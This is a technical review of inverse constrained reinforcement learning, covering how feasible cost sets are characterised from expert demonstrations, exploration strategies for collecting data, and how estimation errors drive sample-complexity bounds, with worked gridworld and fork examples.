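# Exploration strategies for sample-efficient inverse constrained reinforcement learning

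## The problem: inferring what is forbidden, and paying for the data

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer from an expert's behaviour the constraints the expert followed. The methods are given the expert's goal and must recover the constraints well enough that a new agent can pursue the same goal without violating them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, needs someone to write such rules down beforehand, which is hard for many tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway. The gap between cars can be small in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but must be larger in fast, light traffic and bad weather. A competent driver can judge the gap without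 being able to state the formula. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a simpler example. A generic model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², while a particular car on a particular road stays under 100 km/h because of the speed limit and under 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits look the same in the data, since the car never exceeds either.

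Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards instead of prohibitions, so it would explain what the expert avoids with a penalty. Liu and colleagues use two paths to show why the difference matters. The short path goes through a state X and has a reward of 10, the longer one avoids X and has a reward of 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. Either a ban on X or a penalty of, say, 1.5 would explain this choice, since the penalty lowers the short path's reward to 8.5. But if the longer path's reward is only 8 in a new environment, the agent with the penalty goes through X, while the agent with the ban still avoids it. If X is a crossing with people on it, only the ban leads to the desired behavior there.

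### States, actions, rewards and costs

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). It also receives a reward given by the reward function r(s,a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1, so later rewards count for less.

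The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. The advantage is A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). If it is positive, taking a once in state s and then following π gives a higher expected return than following π from the start.

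The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The occupancy measure ρ^π(s,a) adds up to 1 over all state-action pairs, and the expected discounted reward from the start is the sum of ρ^π(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. The occupancy measure is also useful for exploration because it shows roughly how much data a policy will collect on each pair.

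A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s,a), which is never negative, and a cost budget b. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b$$

Value, action value and advantage each have an exact cost counterpart, defined with the cost c in place of the reward r, so one has to distinguish the reward advantage from the cost advantage.

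When b = 0, the constraint is hard. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means the policy must have no chance of taking a costly action. When b is above 0, the constraint is soft. If a single state costs 1 and b is 0.1, the agent may enter that state as long as the expected discounted number of visits is at most 0.1. Individual runs may exceed b as long as the expected cost does not. Soft constraints suit environments with chance in them. A robot that slips on one step in twenty cannot pass a ledge without some risk of going over, so a hard constraint might leave it no way past.

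### Running the problem backwards

In ICRL, everything in the CMDP is fixed except the cost function, and the task is to find costs that make the expert's policy optimal. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, work in the same setting, with observable rewards, unknown constraints and unobserved costs. The reward is assumed to be known because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and fixing the reward removes much of the ambiguity. Some ambiguity remains because a ban on a region that the expert had no reason to enter does not affect the expert's behaviour. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to recover the whole feasible cost set, meaning all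 the cost functions that make the expert optimal while forbidding no more than is needed to do so.

Most ICRL algorithms run in a loop. In a gridworld, a board of cells that the agent crosses one step at a time, the algorithm first computes the best path without any constraint, typically a straight line from start to goal. The expert took a different path, so the algorithm forbids a part of the line that the expert never visited. It then computes the best path under this constraint, compares it with the expert's, extends the forbidden region, and repeats until its path matches the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, which amounts to ruling out as much as possible of what an unconstrained agent would have done without ruling out anything the expert did. Where states are continuous, a classifier can replace the list of forbidden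 cells. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), an outer step fits a constraint that separates the learner's states from the expert's as sharply as possible, and an inner step trains a policy to maximise reward under that constraint.

The loop needs data about the expert to compare policies and data about the environment to solve for a policy, because finding the best path requires knowing where actions lead. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) illustrate this for rewards in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with an expert who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may like carrots, or the treasure may be very hard to reach, and a learner that only watches the expert cannot tell which. Constraints raise the same problem, because a shortcut that the expert declines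 may be forbidden or may just be a worse route than it looks.

### Three ways to get the data

In the setting that requires the least data collection, the learner has only a fixed set of expert trajectories and no further access to the environment or the expert. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) studies a closely related offline IRL setting, where the states come from some behaviour policy (possibly the expert's own) and the actions come from the expert. The paper gave the first results on how to do IRL efficiently in this setting, which was still an open question at the time. Scobee and Sastry also start from a fixed set of demonstrations, but they assume a known model of the environment, so they don't need to estimate transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues cover a group of offline ICRL methods that don't assume a known model.

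A generative model gives the learner far more access to the environment. It is a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses, however remote the state. Yue and colleagues classify Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2023) as ICRL work that relies on one. Metelli and colleagues (2021) also used one in the IRL work on which much of the theory builds.

Under forward exploration, by contrast, the learner begins at a start state and can only sample what it reaches. One observation at the far end of a twenty-cell corridor takes twenty steps, or more if the floor is slippery, though the steps on the way also yield data. Several ICRL methods that interact with their environment, including that of Malik and colleagues (2021), keep the policy's entropy high, meaning they spread their choices over the available actions. Yue and colleagues object that this ignores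 where the estimates of the environment or the expert are poor. Lindner and colleagues had already built an algorithm for inferring rewards, AceIRL, that takes this into account. It needs no generative model, and in the worst case it matches the sample complexity of methods that have one. Yue and colleagues extend the approach to constraints.

### An expert who answers and a rule that stays silent

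In the preprint of the same paper (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), the learner takes an action in each state it visits, then observes the next state and one action sampled from the expert's policy for the current state. The expert must therefore be available throughout exploration. This gives the learner much more than a fixed set of past trajectories would, because it can obtain the expert's choice in states the expert would never have visited.

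*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts methods that query the expert at arbitrary states with methods, such as that of Lindner and colleagues, in which the learner explores and the expert annotates the resulting trajectory. In its own method, the expert produces the trajectory. The paper also notes that if the expert is perfectly rational, observing the expert once in each state is enough to determine the optimal policy. Under that assumption, most of the sampling effort goes into the environment, where a single observation of a random transition reveals little about its probabilities.

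The learner never receives a cost signal. When it enters a forbidden cell, it gets the reward given by the known reward function and moves to the next state as usual. It learns only which action the expert would take in its current state, and it must infer the constraints from those actions. The inference assumes that the expert earns the highest reward of any policy that stays within the cost budget. Yue and colleagues reason that any policy with a higher reward must therefore break a constraint.

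This also means that the learner unknowingly breaks constraints while it explores. That is harmless in a simulator but would not be on a road, and nothing in the inference itself prevents these violations.

### Exploring for reward and exploring for constraints

An agent that explores for reward searches for the best policy and may ignore any region that cannot contain it. The data it collects can therefore be badly suited to inferring constraints, as a small example shows.

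Suppose three corridors lead from a fork to the same goal, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Corridor A is 4 steps long, B is 6 and C is 8, and the expert always takes C. Agents can only move forward inside a corridor, and any constraint is a hard ban on entering one. Moves always succeed in A and C, but the floor of B is slippery, so some moves there leave the agent in place. The learner does not know how often this happens.

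Corridor A is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and C is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.48. A reward-seeking learner tries A, finds no reason to avoid it, and keeps using it. Even without any risk of slipping, B would be worth only 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the learner has no reason to return to it.

It soon becomes clear that A must be forbidden, because the expert avoided it even though entering would have brought about 0.25 more reward. More walks through A add nothing to what is known about the constraints. The status of B is still uncertain. If steps there succeed more than about 74 times in 100, B is a better route than C, and the expert's avoidance of it implies a second prohibition. Below that rate, B is a worse route than C, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided it. Asking the expert again does not help, because the expert chooses C at the fork in both cases. Only repeated steps in B can settle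 the question, and the reward-seeker does not collect those samples.

Random exploration would eventually reach B, but it would put just as much effort into a fourth corridor, thirty steps long, that could not beat C whatever its floor was like. Yue and colleagues propose two strategies: BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), which sends the learner where its estimate of the constraints is least certain, and PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration), which does the same but only with policies that could still be optimal.

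### What a sample-complexity guarantee means

The learner observes transitions and expert choices as random samples, so no finite number of them guarantees exact estimates, and an unlucky run can make the estimates badly wrong. The usual standard is therefore that the result be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its error is at most a target accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the error must be at most 0.1 with probability at least 95%. The sample complexity is a number of interactions sufficient to meet this guarantee.

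The learner is estimating a set of cost functions, so Yue and colleagues, following Metelli and colleagues and Lindner and colleagues, require the recovered set and the true set to be close in both directions. For every cost function that truly fits the expert, the recovered set must contain one that gives nearly the same expected cumulative cost under the optimal policies. Every recovered cost function must also be that close to one that truly fits. Lindner and colleagues liken the first condition to recall and the second to precision. A learner could satisfy the recall condition alone by returning every possible cost function, or the precision condition alone by returning a single one that fits.

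Such guarantees are formulas that show how the number of samples needed grows. For inferring rewards in episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, Lindner and colleagues prove that sampling every state-action pair equally from a generative model needs at most on the order of H⁵·R²·S·A/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible reward and ε is the tolerable error. Halving ε quadruples this figure, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by 32. These are upper bounds, so a learner may need far fewer samples in practice, and a better algorithm may exist. Ruling out a better algorithm would take a lower bound, a proof that no method can succeed with fewer samples. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds for ICRL to future work.

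## Which constraints are compatible with the expert

An expert's behaviour never determines a unique cost function. If a hard constraint keeps the expert out of a one-way corridor, the cost at the entrance could be 1 or 2, or the cost could be on the second cell instead. A learner with perfect knowledge of the environment and unlimited access to the expert still couldn't tell these candidates apart. The accuracy conditions for ICRL therefore compare sets of cost functions.

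### From one reward to a set of rewards

The same problem arose earlier in IRL. Ng and Russell, who brought IRL to Markov decision processes in 2000, defined the task as finding a reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Many reward functions usually qualify. Scobee and Sastry mention the most trivial one, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any expert. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that infinitely many rewards fit the expert no matter how many demonstrations are available.

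Most of the algorithms that followed added a criterion for picking one reward, so the result depends on the criterion as well as on the expert. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) lists maximum margin and maximum entropy among these criteria. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues had instead described the whole feasible reward set, meaning every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. A learner can estimate this set before choosing a single reward.

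The set has a compact description. A reward function belongs to it exactly when one can write it as

$$r(s,a)=-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi^E(a|s)=0]+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

where π^E is the expert's policy, the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the expert never takes a in s and 0 otherwise, ζ(s,a) is any non-negative number, and V is some function of the state. Every action the expert avoids gets a penalty ζ of unknown size, possibly zero. The formula makes no distinction between avoiding an action because it is dangerous and avoiding it because it is useless.

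Yue and colleagues apply the idea to costs, where the learner can make that distinction because the reward is known. It can compute which of the avoided actions would have earned the expert more reward.

### What each action implies about its cost

Suppose three one-way routes lead from a fork to a goal that gives a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the constraint is hard. The expert's route reaches the goal at step 3, counting from 0, so its value is 0.9³ = 0.729. A shortcut reaches the goal at step 1 and has a value of 0.9, and a detour reaches it at step 5 and has a value of about 0.590. At the fork, the shortcut therefore has a reward advantage of 0.9 − 0.729 = +0.171, and the detour has one of about −0.139.

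The feasible cost set has an implicit characterisation, a list of conditions that a cost function must meet. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper from the same group, restate it as follows. All values assume that the agent follows the expert's policy afterwards, and the conditions apply to every state and action:

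- If the expert takes the action, so π^E(a|s) > 0, then Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s).
- If the expert avoids the action although A^r(s,a) > 0, then Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s).
- If the expert avoids the action and A^r(s,a) ≤ 0, then Q^c(s,a) ≤ V^c(s).

Q^c − V^c is the cost advantage, so the conditions fix its sign for each action. For the three routes they give:

| First move at the fork | Value | Reward advantage | Cost advantage |
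|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.900 | +0.171 | positive |
| Detour | 0.590 | −0.139 | zero or less |

Under a hard constraint, the expert's route has zero cost, so V^c is 0 at the fork and the shortcut must have a positive cost somewhere along it. Because costs are never negative, the detour's cost of "zero or less" must be zero at every step.

Only the condition on the shortcut is an inference about what the expert was forbidden to do. The expert would not take the detour whether or not it was banned. The feasible cost set leaves the detour permitted because it includes only the prohibitions needed to explain the expert's behavior.

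### Why a better action must cost more

The argument for the shortcut also works for soft constraints. Suppose the expert visits a state s and avoids an action a that has a positive reward advantage there. A second policy copies the expert everywhere, except that in s it takes a with a small probability θ. This policy earns more reward than the expert for any θ above 0, and the difference between their expected costs shrinks to zero as θ does.

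If the expert had any budget left over, the switch with a small enough θ would give a better policy that stays within the budget. An optimal expert must therefore have used the entire budget. The cost advantage of a must also be positive, because if a cost the same as what the expert does in s, or less, the switch would earn more reward without using more of the budget.

Suppose the budget b is 0.1, the first step into the shortcut has a cost of 1, and the other routes have no cost. An expert who always takes the 0.729 route uses none of the budget. Taking the shortcut one time in ten would have an average cost of 0.1, which is within the budget, and would raise the expected reward to about 0.746. So this expert is not optimal, and the inference would not apply to it. Under a hard constraint, the budget is zero, so the expert never has any left over.

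Earlier work on constraint inference used similar reasoning. According to Scobee and Sastry, Chou and colleagues (2018) sampled trajectories that do better than the demonstrated ones and looked for constraints among the features that appear only in the better trajectories. This method also did not specify which of the possible constraints to prefer.

### The explicit form

The conditions make it possible to check a given cost function. To generate all the cost functions in the set, one needs the explicit form:

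$$c = A\,\zeta+(E-\gamma P)\,V$$

or, for a single state and action,

$$c(s,a)=A^{r,\pi^E}(s,a)\,\zeta(s,a)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

A is the reward advantage over the expert's policy, and it follows from the known reward, the transition probabilities P and the expert's choices. ζ is a non-negative number for each state-action pair. V(s) is the expected discounted cost of following the expert from state s. E copies V(s) to every action in s, so that one can subtract γP V, the discounted average of V over the next states.

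The three conditions fix only the sign of the cost advantage, which matches that of the reward advantage, so we can write Q^c(s,a) − V^c(s) as A(s,a)·ζ(s,a) with ζ ≥ 0. The cost of a single step is Q^c(s,a) minus the discounted cost expected after that step, which gives the expression above.

For the shortcut, A is 0.171. If V is zero everywhere, the cost of entering is 0.171·ζ, so ζ = 5.85 gives a cost of 1 and ζ = 11.7 gives a cost of 2. Both costs belong to the set. For the detour, A is −0.139. Costs cannot be negative, so ζ must be 0 and the detour's cost is zero. Yue, Wang and colleagues require only ζ ≥ 0 in general, but ζ must be strictly positive for the shortcut, because with ζ = 0 it would cost no more than the expert's route, which contradicts the condition for better actions.

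V accounts for the uncertainty about where on a route the cost lies. Suppose entering the shortcut is free but moving on from the cell behind the entrance costs 1. Then V is 1 in that cell and 0 at the fork. The entrance costs 0.171·ζ − 0.9·1, which is zero when ζ is about 5.26. This cost function also belongs to the set, and the expert behaves the same way at the fork. The V terms cancel along any path except for V at the start, so they shift costs along the path without changing how the policies compare.

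The formula for rewards has the same V terms, but in place of A·ζ it has an arbitrary penalty on every action the expert avoids. In the cost formula, the known reward determines which of those actions get a cost.

Under a hard constraint, the budget is zero, so any positive cost keeps the agent off the forbidden path, and a learner doesn't need to determine whether that cost is 1 or 2. A reward penalty, by contrast, works only if it outweighs the extra reward of that path. The size of the cost does matter under a soft constraint, because a budget of 1 allows one visit to a cell that costs 1 but only half a visit, on average, to a cell that costs 2.

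### When the expert mixes costly and free actions

The characterisation assumes that either the constraint is hard, or it is soft and the expert's policy is deterministic, meaning that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. This assumption is needed because of the condition that every action the expert takes has the same expected cost.

This kind of condition is harmless in ordinary IRL. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli note that it only matters there whether the expert takes an action, not how often, because an unconstrained expert takes only optimal actions. Under a soft constraint, the frequency also matters, since an expert may take a costly action only some of the time because the budget does not allow it every time.

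The fork with b = 0.1 is such a case. The best policy takes the shortcut, which costs 1, one time in ten and otherwise takes the usual route, which costs 0, so its expected cost is 0.1. Because the expert takes both routes, the condition requires each to have an expected cost of exactly 0.1. The true cost function does not meet this condition, so it is excluded from the set. The cost functions that do meet it assign the same cost to both routes, and an agent constrained by them could take the shortcut every time, at ten times the permitted cost.

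This problem does not arise with hard constraints, because every action the expert takes then has an expected cost of zero, no matter how the expert mixes them. It also does not arise with a deterministic expert, because the average over a single action is that action's cost.

A deterministic expert, however, is optimal under a soft constraint only if a fixed choice in each state is the best way to use the budget. At this fork, a policy that never randomises uses either 0 or 1, and neither is the best use of a budget of 0.1.

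Even then, the three conditions do not guarantee that the expert is optimal. Take a single decision with b = 0.1. The expert's action earns 0.5 and costs 0.1. One alternative earns 1 and costs 0.2, and another earns 0.4 and costs nothing. All three conditions hold, and the expert uses the entire budget. But choosing each alternative half the time earns 0.7 for the same cost of 0.1, so the expert is not optimal under this cost function. The conditions cover only single deviations, not mixtures in which one action's lower cost offsets another's higher cost. A hard constraint would exclude the costlier alternative from the mixture, so the characterisation is better supported there than for soft constraints, where Yue, Wang and colleagues state it in the same "if and only if" form.

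### Bans that no exploration can reveal

The feasible cost set excludes a ban on the detour by convention. If the set were defined only by the expert's optimality, a cost function that bans the detour would qualify, since the expert takes the 0.729 route with or without the ban. Requiring minimality removes this cost function. So if the detour really is forbidden, even a learner that recovers the feasible set perfectly will not find the true cost function, because the set does not contain it.

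More data would not change this. Even if a learner walked the detour ten thousand times, it would receive no cost signal. It would only estimate the detour's reward advantage of −0.139 more precisely, which would confirm that the expert had no reason to go there.

The learner can find out more, however, by asking the expert about states off its usual path. Suppose that agents can now turn around inside the detour, and that the forbidden part is the cell five moves after the fork. The learner asks the expert what to do one cell earlier, four moves after the fork. Going on would reach the goal in two moves, worth 0.9, while going back to the fork and taking the usual route would take eight, worth about 0.48. If the expert turns back, going on has a positive reward advantage and must carry a cost. The ban therefore changes what the expert does here, even though it has no effect at the fork.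 This is one reason the conditions apply to every state, and why it helps to have an expert who can answer in any state the learner explores.

A constraint stays hidden if it doesn't reduce the reward the expert can get from any state. For example, a forbidden dead end beside the route stays hidden because entering it wastes time wherever the agent comes from. A forbidden one-way detour also stays hidden, since an expert placed inside it has no choice to make. Some of the forbidden cells in the gridworld experiments stay hidden for this reason.

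Such bans can matter when the environment changes. If a rockfall closes the expert's usual route, an agent that plans with the recovered costs will take the detour even if it was forbidden all along, because the data contain no evidence of the ban. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that, with hard constraints, the recovered costs keep an agent from taking forbidden actions in a new environment if those actions have a positive reward advantage in both the old environment and the new one. The detour had a negative advantage in the old environment, so this guarantee does not cover it.

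One could forbid everything the expert did not do. The same paper calls this a trivial solution, because it can make the resulting policy far from optimal. After the rockfall, an agent under this ban could not reach the goal, even if the detour were safe. The minimal set makes the opposite error by allowing everything that is not proven forbidden. Which error is worse depends on the application. The minimal set seems reasonable for a delivery robot in a warehouse, but near people it may be better to treat the unexplained areas as unknown and ask. A demonstration with a different goal, for which the detour is the fastest way, would also show whether the detour is allowed.

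### Choosing a single constraint set by likelihood

Instead of describing all the compatible constraints, Scobee and Sastry choose the set that makes the demonstrations most likely. Their expert is only approximately optimal. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

$$P(\xi)\propto e^{\beta R(\xi)}$$

as long as no constraint rules it out. The parameter β measures how closely the expert sticks to the best trajectory: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfect optimality. A constraint removes trajectories, and the remaining ones become more likely in proportion.

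At the fork with β = 20, the expert's route has a probability of about 3% if nothing is forbidden, because nearly all the probability is on the shortcut. Forbidding the shortcut raises this to 94%, while forbidding only the detour leaves it at about 3%. Comparing likelihoods therefore gives the same prohibition as the feasible cost set and, unlike that set, also ranks the candidates.

But maximizing likelihood favors forbidding the detour as well as the shortcut, because this raises the probability of the expert's route from 94% to 100%. The gain is much larger with a less careful expert. At β = 1, the route has a probability of 53% when only the shortcut is forbidden and 100% when both are. An unrestricted search for the most likely constraints would therefore forbid everything the expert did not do. Keeping the constraint set small requires limiting the candidates or stopping once another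 constraint adds little likelihood. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, so it would forbid the shortcut first, and whether it also forbids the detour depends on when it stops. The feasible cost set needs no stopping rule because minimality is part of its definition.

Both approaches are sensitive to mistakes by the expert. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single demonstration that takes the shortcut makes it impossible to infer the ban, and the method may return a less restrictive set of constraints. In the feasible cost set, if the expert takes the shortcut with any positive probability, its cost advantage must be zero.

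### Routes exactly as good as the expert's

Suppose the fork has a fourth route that mirrors the expert's and also arrives at step 3. The expert always goes left. Does this mean that the right-hand route is forbidden?

In the 2024 preprint of their paper on exploration, Yue, Li and Liu write that a route that leaves the expert's path but earns equal reward must violate a constraint. On their ICML 2025 poster, they write instead that if a policy achieves the same or lower reward, the constraints "may or may not be violated".

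The poster's reading fits the characterisation. The right-hand route has a reward advantage of zero, and Yue, Wang and colleagues put such actions in the same group as worse ones, where the cost advantage is at most zero. In the explicit form, A·ζ is zero for any ζ, so no cost function in the set gives the right-hand route a higher cost than the left. The budget argument doesn't support a ban either. Switching to the right would earn the expert no more reward, so an optimal expert could go left out of habit.

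The preprint's answer would have some support under Scobee and Sastry's model of the expert, in which two open routes with equal reward are equally likely. If both routes were open, the expert would go left ten times out of ten with a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so a ban on the right route would be the better explanation. Yue, Li and Liu, however, assume only that the expert is optimal, and an optimal expert can break ties in any way.

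## How estimation errors reach the constraints, and the cost of uniform sampling

The reward advantages in the fork example, +0.171 for the shortcut and −0.139 for the detour, were calculated with exact knowledge of the environment and the expert. A learner has only samples of both, so its advantages are slightly wrong. If an error changes the sign of an advantage, the learner can miss a real constraint or infer a false one. Yue and colleagues work out how errors in estimating the environment and the expert affect the inferred costs. They use this to derive the number of samples needed for a guarantee. The derivation is simplest for a learner that can sample every state and action equally often.

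### Counting transitions and expert choices

The learner estimates both unknowns by counting. Let N(s,a) be the number of times it has tried action a in state s, and N(s,a,s′) the number of those tries that led to s′. Let N^E(s) be the number of expert choices it has observed in s, and N^E(s,a) the number of those that were a. Yue, Wang and colleagues use the observed frequencies as estimates:

$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}},\qquad \hat\pi^E(a|s)=\frac{N^E(s,a)}{\max\{1,N^E(s)\}}$$

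The maximum only prevents a division by zero before the first visit.

In the three-corridor example, the slippery corridor B was better than the expert's route if steps there succeed more than about 74% of the time. A learner that succeeds on 15 of 20 such steps estimates a success rate of 75%, which suggests that B is banned. But an estimate from 20 tries is typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, so this is hardly evidence of a ban.

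### How the two errors combine

The explicit form of the feasible cost set writes each cost function as c = A^r ζ + (E − γP)V, with A^r the reward advantage. Take any true cost function, with its ζ and V, and put the same ζ and V into the formula with the estimated quantities. This gives a cost function ĉ in the estimated set, and the difference between the two is

$$c-\hat c=(A^r-\hat A^r)\,\zeta-\gamma\,(P-\hat P)\,V$$

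An error in the estimated transitions therefore affects the inferred constraints in two ways. It makes the learner wrong about which costs follow an action, and it distorts the reward advantage, which ζ then multiplies. An error in the estimated expert policy affects the constraints only through the reward advantage.

For the advantage itself, Yue, Wang and colleagues give the bound

$$|A^r-\hat A^r|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big|(P-\hat P)\hat V^r\big|+\frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\,\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)P\,V^r\big|$$

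The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because a mistake about the environment can recur at every later step, and the discount weights on those steps sum to 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. The factor of 2 appears because the advantage is an action value minus a state value, and wrong transition probabilities can distort both.

What remains is to bound the sampling errors in P̂ and π̂^E. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent samples can stray from its true mean. If the samples span a range M, the deviation exceeds M·√(log(2/p)/(2N)) with probability at most p. The rewards ahead lie between 0 and Rmax/(1−γ) and the costs ahead between 0 and Cmax/(1−γ), where Rmax and Cmax are the largest reward and cost of a single step. Putting these ranges into the two formulas gives the confidence width, the proven bound on the error of the cost:

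$$|c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)|\le \mathcal C(s,a)=\min\Big\{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell(s,a)}{2N(s,a)}},\;C_{\max}\Big\}$$

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{\min^{+}|A^r|}+(1-\gamma)\right),\qquad \ell(s,a)=\log\frac{36\,SA\,N(s,a)^2}{\delta}$$

SA is the number of state-action pairs, and min⁺|A^r| is the smallest nonzero absolute value of the reward advantage. The logarithm ℓ makes the bound hold for all pairs and all sample sizes at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Since ℓ grows slowly, the width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples.

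For example, with γ = 0.9, Rmax = Cmax = 1, a smallest advantage of 0.1, 200 pairs and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.113 after 1,000 samples of every pair. The bound on the advantage error is 351 times the square root, or about 40, and the bound on the cost error is 3,519 times the square root, or about 400. No cost exceeds 1, so the minimum in the formula sets the width to 1, which does not rule out any error.

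### Why small reward advantages are expensive

The number ζ converts a reward advantage into a cost. If the shortcut has a cost of 1 and a reward advantage of 0.1, then ζ is 10, and an error of 0.01 in the advantage becomes an error of 0.1 in the cost. If the reward advantage is only 0.01, then ζ is 100, and the same error can reduce the estimated cost to zero. This is why σ grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks.

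When an avoided action would have earned far more than the expert's choice, even a crude estimate shows that a constraint must have forbidden it. The smaller the difference, the more precisely the learner has to estimate both values to tell whether a constraint is needed to explain the choice. Because σ uses the smallest advantage in the whole environment, a very small advantage in a single state increases the width everywhere.

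The derivation has two weak points. The first is its assumption that ζ is at most Cmax/min⁺|A^r|. This is correct if following the expert incurs no cost from any state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose entering the shortcut costs 1 and the next move inside it also costs 1. The cost advantage of entering is then 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so ζ = 1.9/0.171 ≈ 11.1. But the smallest advantage at the fork is 0.139, which would limit ζ to 7.2. The limit Cmax/((1−γ)·min⁺|A^r|) always holds, because costs along a path can add up to Cmax/(1−γ), but it would make σ about ten times larger at γ = 0.9.

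The other weak point is that the width at a pair depends only on how often the learner has sampled that pair. Suppose that entering corridor B always succeeds and only the later steps are slippery. Sampling the entrance more than once adds no information, but the advantage of entering still depends on the slippery steps further in. The bound on the advantage is therefore valid only if its right-hand side uses the largest sampling errors over all pairs. Feasible reward sets don't have this problem, because their formula contains no advantage that the learner must compute from the rest of the environment. The published widths are unaffected under uniform sampling, where every pair has the same count, but they are doubtful for a learner that samples some pairs much more than others.

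### When is the recovered set accurate enough?

An error in the cost of one step matters mainly through its effect on a policy's total cost. If each step's cost is off by at most e, the expected discounted total is off by at most e/(1−γ). To guarantee a total within 0.1 at γ = 0.9, each step's cost must be within 0.01.

Yue and colleagues define recall and precision through these totals. Write Q_c^π(s,a) for the cost action value of a policy π under the cost function c. Recall then requires, for every c in the true set:

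$$\inf_{\hat c}\;\sup_{\pi^*}\;\big|Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_{\hat c}^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Here ĉ ranges over the recovered set and π* over the policies optimal under c, and the inequality must hold for every state and action. Precision is defined the same way, with the roles of c and ĉ exchanged.

At the fork with a hard constraint and ε = 0.1, recall and precision fail for different estimation errors. If the learner's estimate of the shortcut's reward advantage is negative, every recovered cost function assigns the shortcut a cost of 0, while the true set contains one that assigns it 1, so recall fails. Precision alone would not reveal this error, because the true set also contains cost functions that assign the shortcut only 0.01. If instead the learner's estimate for the detour is positive, the recovered set contains a cost function that assigns the detour a cost of 1, and no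 cost function in the true set is close to it, so precision fails.

Exact ties are harder to handle. The route that mirrors the expert's has a reward advantage of exactly zero, so under a hard constraint every true cost function assigns it zero cost. If its floor is slippery, the learner's estimate of that advantage will almost never be exactly zero. If the estimate is +0.002 and ζ = 500, the recovered set contains a cost of 1 for this route, and precision fails. More samples bring the estimate closer to zero, but it can still be positive about half the time. The sample bounds do not cover this case because min⁺ excludes exact zeros. A learner could avoid the problem by treating very small advantages as zero, provided it knew how small a true positive advantage can be.

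### Sampling every pair equally

The simplest strategy uses a generative model, so the learner can sample any state-action pair without first having to reach that state. In each round, the learner samples every pair equally often and observes a next state and an expert choice each time. It then updates the estimates and divides the largest confidence width by 1 − γ. It stops when the result is at most ε. This stopping rule is meant to ensure both recall and precision.

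The number of samples follows by setting the stopping value equal to ε:

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}}=\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N=\frac{\sigma^2\,\ell}{2\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

N also appears inside ℓ, but only in a logarithm, so a few rounds of substitution settle it. With SA pairs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is

$$n\lesssim\frac{\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

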